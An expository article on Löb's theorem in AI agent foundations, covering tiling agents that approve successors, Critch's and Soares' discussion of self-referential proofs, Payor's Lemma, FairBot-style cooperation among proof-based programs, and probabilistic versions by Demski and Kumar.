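Löb's theorem is an obstacle for an agent deciding whether to build a successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 draft about tiling agents, which can approve successors that reason and choose the same way they do.

Suppose that an agent takes an action only if some theory T proves that the action is safe. One action open to it is to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The agent can't check the successor's future proofs one by one, because it doesn't know what situations the successor will face. It needs a general guarantee that the successor's actions will be safe. Since the successor does a only if T proves "a is safe", T has to prove

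□(a is safe) → a is safe

for every action a, where □ now means "provable in T". By Löb's theorem, T then already proves that every action is safe, including the harmful ones. If the agent wants to rely on all of the successor's conclusions, it needs T ⊢ □φ → φ for every sentence φ. Taking φ to be 1=0 shows that such a T is inconsistent and proves everything.

The two FairBots use the same implication, but only for the sentence E. Their code makes the implication provable, because a proof that they cooperate causes them to cooperate. Löb's theorem then gives E, which is the outcome their designers wanted. But a proof that an action is safe doesn't make the action safe, so the successor's code can't make the implication provable in the same way. The agent would have to assume that T's proofs are reliable, and T can't prove that about itself.

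One response is to trust only weaker theories. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, a post about this problem, describes a sequence of theories PA(0), PA(1), PA(2), ..., each of which can rely on the proofs of the earlier ones. In a repeated game, the program AI(n) may stake its winnings on another program only if it finds a proof in PA(n) that the other program is safe. AI(7) accepts AI(6), because PA(7) can infer that whatever PA(6) proves safe is safe. This reasoning doesn't let AI(7) accept a copy of itself. Each hand-over therefore goes to a program with a lower number, and after at most seven of them AI(0) is in charge, with no weaker theory in the sequence to trust.

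Limiting the length of the successor's proofs helps only if the agent can trust them without checking every candidate itself. For any fixed n and φ, PA does prove "if φ has a proof of at most n characters, then φ". If such a proof exists, PA proves φ. If not, PA can prove that none exists by checking every candidate, but an agent that does this has done the successor's work itself. A single proof covering every n would cover proofs of any length, and Löb's theorem would apply again. The agent would need a short proof for its particular n, and whether there is one seems to depend on the same kind of question that Duclaux and colleagues left open. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the 2013 draft, already listed the lack of a good bounded method among the deeper problems.

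The same post left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions. A later proposal uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The method treats these probabilities as prices and requires that no efficient trader with limited risk can make unlimited profit by betting against them. An agent could then have high confidence in its successor's conclusions without proving □φ → φ, so Löb's theorem wouldn't directly rule this out. *seeking collaborators*, a post recruiting researchers for this work, reports only "a limited tiling result" so far for agents that use logical induction to make decisions.

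## Attempts to do without the self-referential sentence

Löb's Lemma makes Ψ easier to handle but doesn't remove it. Critch has tried twice to do without Ψ. In November 2022, he asked for a "Quinean" proof. In February 2023, he used a lemma by the researcher James Payor that can be proved without an auxiliary sentence.

### A proof that refers to itself

A program that prints its own code is called a quine. It typically contains a string with a template of the program, and instructions for printing that string twice, once as code and once in quotation marks. Critch wanted a proof of p built on the same principle. Given the hypothesis ⊢ □p → p, it would run roughly like this:

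1. This very proof is a proof of p.
2. So □p.
3. □p → p, by hypothesis.
4. So p.

Critch expected readers to find this less strange than Ψ, because documents such as bylaws often refer to themselves, while single sentences rarely do.

Yudkowsky asked whether lines 1 and 2 would prove □p for every p, since they don't seem to use the hypothesis. They depend on it indirectly, because line 1 is true only if the whole list proves p, which requires line 3. The difficulty is establishing line 1. The proof can't include a separate check of each of its lines, because it would then need as many lines as it already has, plus three more at the end.

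One commenter suggested letting n be the code of the usual Löb proof of p and replacing line 1 with "n codes a proof of p". PA can verify this line by calculation, so the new proof is valid, but nobody could follow it without knowing the usual proof. Another commenter pointed to a proof that Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein had checked in the proof assistant Agda. Critch replied that this proof still uses Ψ.

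### Löb's theorem as recursion

The longest reply, apparently by the AI researcher Nate Soares, argued that the proposal hides the usual proof inside line 1. Soares compared Löb's theorem to the Y combinator, a device from the lambda calculus. The lambda calculus is a minimal programming language in which everything is a function and functions have no names, so a function can't call itself by name. The Y combinator makes recursion possible anyway:

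Y f = g(g), where g(s) = f(s(s)).

Substituting g for s gives g(g) = f(g(g)), so Y f = f(Y f). For example, let f turn any function h into the function that returns 1 at 0 and n × h(n−1) at larger n. Then Y f is the factorial function.

Proofs can be treated as functions too, with a proof of A → B turning any proof of A into a proof of B. The hypothesis of Löb's theorem is then a function f that takes the code of a proof of p and returns a proof of p. With quotation marks for codes, Löb's theorem becomes

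löb f = g("g"), where g(s) = f(s("s")).

Here s is the code of a proof of Ψ. Since Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → p, that proof can be applied to its own code, and s("s") stands for the resulting coded proof of p. Each line of Critch's six-line proof corresponds to a part of this program.

| Line | In PA | In the program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ⊢ □Ψ → □p | the step from s to s("s") |
| 2 | ⊢ □p → p | f |
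| 3 | ⊢ □Ψ → p | g, which takes that step and then applies f |
| 4 | ⊢ Ψ | g again, now as a proof of Ψ |
| 5 | ⊢ □Ψ | "g" |
| 6 | ⊢ p | g("g") |

The parallel also explains Ψ's odd form. In the Y combinator, s is both a function and the input to that function, so anything of its type S must also be a function from S to whatever f returns. Adding a layer of quotation to this requirement gives Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → p).

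Soares saw two ways to read Critch's proposal. One corresponds to writing f(f(f(...))) without end, which would make the proof infinite. The other corresponds to f(Y f), which is no simpler than Y f. The proof that cites the code n is of the second kind. Soares suggested that Critch first look for a simpler replacement for the Y combinator, which doesn't involve quotation.

Critch agreed that the new proof would need much of the same machinery and would probably be longer, but argued that it would still be worth having for people such as lawyers who are used to documents that refer to themselves. Critch guessed that it would take three months to write, and the discussion ended without a proof.

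Soares is right that a proof of Löb's theorem can't avoid the machinery of self-reference. Suppose we read □X as X. Necessitation, internal necessitation and box distributivity all hold on this reading, and so does □p → p for every p. If Löb's theorem followed from those rules alone, it would hold on this reading too, and every sentence would be provable. Any proof of the theorem therefore needs another source of self-reference. This argument doesn't settle whether lawyers would prefer the self-reference to be in the whole proof or in one sentence.

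A reader of *Löb's Lemma* used the same parallel to object to splitting the proof. The reader thought the split hides the theorem's computational content, which is that it produces a fixed point of the function f. The reader offered a one-line proof, credited to a 2016 blog post by the computer scientist Neel Krishnaswami, that amounts to the formula for löb f above. The objection has some merit, because g needs both s("s") and f, and the split puts s("s") in the lemma and f in the main proof. But the one-line version is easier only for readers who are comfortable treating proofs as programs.

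### Payor's Lemma

Payor's Lemma states that if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x. Critch published it with this proof:

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), by necessitation and box distributivity.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x. **This is the hypothesis.**
4. ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), by necessitation.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof uses neither Ψ nor internal necessitation. It also survives reading □X as X, because the hypothesis then reduces to x itself.

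Line 4, □x → x, is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem. We would need Ψ to prove x from that line alone, but with the hypothesis of Payor's Lemma we can finish the proof in two more steps. The lemma is therefore not a new proof of Löb's theorem. To derive the theorem from it, we would have to get from □x → x to □(□x → x) → x, and the obvious way uses □(□x → x) → □x, which is Löb's theorem in the form that PA itself proves. Payor's Lemma is useful when we can choose the hypothesis, for example when we design the programs that have to satisfy it.

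Critch applied it to a group of three agents. Let A, B and C be the sentences "the first agent cooperates", "the second agent cooperates" and "the third agent cooperates", and let E be A ∧ B ∧ C. The agents may use different proof systems, provided that each extends PA. Write □_A X for "the first agent's system proves X", and similarly for the others, and write □_E X for "all three systems prove X". The agents satisfy

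- ⊢ □_A(□_E E → E) → A
- ⊢ □_B(□_E E → E) → B
- ⊢ □_C(□_E E → E) → C

Each agent cooperates if it can prove that provable group cooperation implies group cooperation. Critch calls this implication, □_E E → E, the group's trustworthiness. Combining the three conditions gives ⊢ □_E(□_E E → E) → E. Since □_E obeys necessitation and box distributivity, Payor's Lemma gives ⊢ E, so everyone cooperates.

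### Six lines or eighteen?

Critch described this argument as roughly three times shorter than one that starts by proving Löb's theorem, about 6 lines instead of about 18, but didn't break down either number. The lemma takes six lines and the group theorem another six, three of which state the agents' conditions, so the whole argument has 12. Adding the same six lines for the group theorem to a 12-line textbook proof of Löb's theorem gives 18. If the 18 comes from there, the fair comparison is 12 lines with 18, or with 16 if we use Critch's own ten-line proof of Löb's theorem.

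The larger saving is that Payor's Lemma doesn't need internal necessitation, the rule that took Paulson thousands of lines to prove. Neither count includes this saving, because both take the rules for □ as given. But it applies only to proving that the agents cooperate. A reader of *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, a 2023 post by the AI researcher Abram Demski, noted that the proof that such agents avoid exploitation still uses internal necessitation.

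Payor gave that proof for a program in a two-player game that cooperates exactly when it can prove "if I provably cooperate, my opponent cooperates". If A means that the program cooperates and B means that its opponent does, then the program's code gives ⊢ A ↔ □(□A → B).

1. ⊢ A → □A, by internal necessitation, since A is equivalent to a sentence that begins with □.
2. ⊢ A → □□A, by internal necessitation again.
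3. ⊢ A → (□□A → □B), from the code and box distributivity.
4. ⊢ A → □B, from lines 2 and 3.

So the program cooperates only if its opponent provably does. The converse also holds, because a proof of B easily yields a proof of □A → B. Hence ⊢ A ↔ □B, so with unlimited proof search this "Payorian FairBot" follows the same rule as the original FairBot, but Payor's Lemma changes how hard it is to prove that two of them cooperate.

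### Cooperating for the wrong reason

Under the agents' condition, an agent that proved E has no proof would cooperate, because □E → E would follow trivially. A reader asked why any agent would give itself this "self-destructive" property.

Payor replied that the case never arises, since a proof that E is unprovable would also prove PA consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Payor conceded that the construction may work only because two oddities cancel out, but thought it rested on the sound idea that an agent should cooperate if choosing to do so leads to a good outcome. Payor said that Alice avoids endlessly simulating Bob simulating Alice by treating Bob's conclusion about her as determined by her own choice.

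This defence depends on □ covering proofs of every length. PA can prove that a sentence has no proof of up to k characters, so an agent with a long enough search could prove this about E and cooperate with a defector. A practical version would need limits that prevent this. In the comments, Critch suggested a bounded lemma with a short limit on the inner search and a long one on the outer search, but had not yet written out the calculations.

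### Payor's second thoughts

Payor's follow-up, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), contains an even simpler two-player case. The first player cooperates if it can prove □A → B, and the second is a FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove A. □A → B is provable directly from the second player's code, so the first player finds the proof and cooperates. The second player can prove this, so it cooperates too.

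For larger groups, Payor suggests that everyone rely on a shared mechanism X, which activates if it can prove that everyone would cooperate given a proof that X activates. Each member then has to verify only X. But a group that leaves the checking to one leader or process is easier to manipulate.

While writing the post, Payor noticed that the mechanism "really does echo Löb's theorem". The same method proves the theorem, starting from the assumption ⊢ □p → p and a sentence X with ⊢ X ↔ □(X → p).

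1. ⊢ X → □X, by internal necessitation.
2. ⊢ X → □p, from line 1 and the definition of X, by box distributivity.
3. ⊢ X → p, from line 2 and the hypothesis.
4. ⊢ □(X → p), by necessitation, so ⊢ X.
5. ⊢ p, from lines 3 and 4.

X is Ψ in another form. Putting a box on both sides of the definition of Ψ gives ⊢ □Ψ ↔ □(□Ψ → p), so □Ψ is the kind of sentence that X has to be. The method therefore needs the self-referential sentence again when it has to prove Löb's theorem in general. Payor had hoped the constructions would reach results that Löb's theorem doesn't, and was left "confused" about whether they do. In a later edit to the post, Payor regains some optimism because of the probabilistic results described below, but reports having no good account of why the constructions should be better founded.

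### Two worlds deep

A LessWrong post from March 2026 uses Kripke models to make a different case for Payor's approach. A Kripke model is a collection of possible worlds, some of which are visible from others, and □X holds at a world if X holds at every world visible from it. To show that two Payorian FairBots cooperate, we assume that the first one defects and look for a contradiction. The programs' code gives A ↔ □(□A → B) and B ↔ □(□B → A) at every world.

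1. Suppose A is false at the starting world. Then □A → B fails at some visible world, which we call u. At u, □A is true and B is false.
2. Since B is false at u, □B → A fails at some world v visible from u. At v, A is false.
3. But □A is true at u, so A is true at v, which is a contradiction.

In the post's interpretation, u is the first program's simulation of its opponent, and v is that simulated opponent's simulation of the first program. The regress stops at v because the first program's cooperation was already assumed provable at u. According to the post, this matches how people think about each other ("I imagine you imagining me"). The same exercise with ordinary FairBots required adding Ψ by hand and going four worlds deep.

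The number four partly reflects the author's method. Standard models of provability logic also rule out infinite chains of visible worlds, and under that condition ordinary FairBots don't need Ψ either. At a world from which no others are visible, □A and □B hold automatically, so both programs cooperate there. Working backwards from such worlds shows that they cooperate at every earlier world. This argument may have to pass through any number of worlds, whereas Payor's always stops after two. Payor's argument also doesn't require every world visible from u to be visible from the starting world, which is the condition on these models that corresponds to internal necessitation.

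The author hadn't thought to try the Payorian FairBot against DefectBot, a program that always defects, before writing the post, and later found a problem with that match. The Payorian FairBot does defect against DefectBot, but PA can't prove that it does, just as it can't for the original FairBot.

This limitation matters for programs that must reason about such matches. In the discussion under the post, the author proposed a PrudentBot that cooperates if it can prove two things: that its opponent cooperates if there is a proof that PrudentBot cooperates, and that its opponent defects if there is a proof that PrudentBot defects. Against FairBot, the second condition amounts to "if PA proves that PrudentBot defects, it doesn't also prove that PrudentBot cooperates". An inconsistent PA would prove both, so PA can't prove this condition, and the proposed PrudentBot never cooperates with FairBot.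 The author called this apparently fatal to the proposal. As a commenter explains in *Is there only one FairBot?*, the earlier PrudentBot avoids the problem by testing its opponent's match with DefectBot in a stronger theory, PA plus the statement that PA is consistent.

### From proof to probability

The strongest reason to prefer Payor's Lemma may be that it could work for uncertain agents. In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), Demski reads □x as belief in x and □(□x → x) as trust that a belief in x would be reliable. By Löb's theorem, an agent has such trust only if it already believes x. This doesn't hold for probabilistic beliefs, since someone can trust their estimate of the chance of rain while thinking rain unlikely.

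Demski also considers Löbian cooperation fragile. If an agent is nearly certain that two proof systems are sound, it shouldn't matter much which one it uses, but the choice can decide whether two agents cooperate.

Demski had proposed a probabilistic version of Payor's Lemma in March 2023. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* replaces □ with B, where B(x) means that x has a probability above a fixed threshold c. Ordinary box distributivity then seems to fail. If c is 0.9, and both x and x → y have probabilities just above 0.9, the probability of y is only guaranteed to be above 0.8. In general, the threshold drops from c to 2c − 1, which blocks the proof of Löb's theorem.

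Payor's proof uses distributivity only at line 2, where it starts from a conditional that is already proved. That step needs only a weaker rule: if ⊢ x → y, then ⊢ B(x) → B(y). The rule is plausible for probabilities, because a statement can't be more probable than something it implies. With this rule and necessitation, the same six lines prove that if ⊢ B(B(x) → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

It remained open whether a reasonable theory of probability can satisfy these rules when its sentences may refer to their own probabilities. Demski's two basic axioms are consistent, but only trivially, because assigning probability 1 to everything satisfies them. Demski did not show that they remain consistent when the other usual laws of probability are added, and presented the result as provisional.

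In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Kumar (2023) claimed to have found a suitable theory in earlier work by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two rational numbers, Christiano's system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. Kumar's argument also assumes that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when it is provable.

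Demski pointed out that this assumption is false. Let L be the sentence "L has probability less than 1". If L had probability less than 1, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of L, which is a contradiction. So L must have probability 1, although it is false and unprovable. Kumar's derivations of both rules depend on the assumption, so the argument as published doesn't work. Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused" but stood by some of its core intuitions.

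A reader of Kumar's post proposed a version for agents that are only likely to cooperate when their condition is met. Its conclusion is that the group assigns cooperation a probability above a certain threshold. Demski found it interesting that the argument allows for unreliable agents, but noted that this conclusion is less closely tied to what the agents do.

Even a sound probabilistic lemma wouldn't tell an agent how to act in general. Critch's agents follow a fixed strategy for a game in which someone has already defined what counts as cooperation. In 2025 Demski tried to turn the lemma into a procedure for arbitrary decisions, by analogy with a procedure based on Löb's theorem, but he could not find a version for probabilities and was unsure the analogy was right. LessWrong's reference page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still uses the words "If it works out" to introduce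 the prospect of cooperation under uncertainty.
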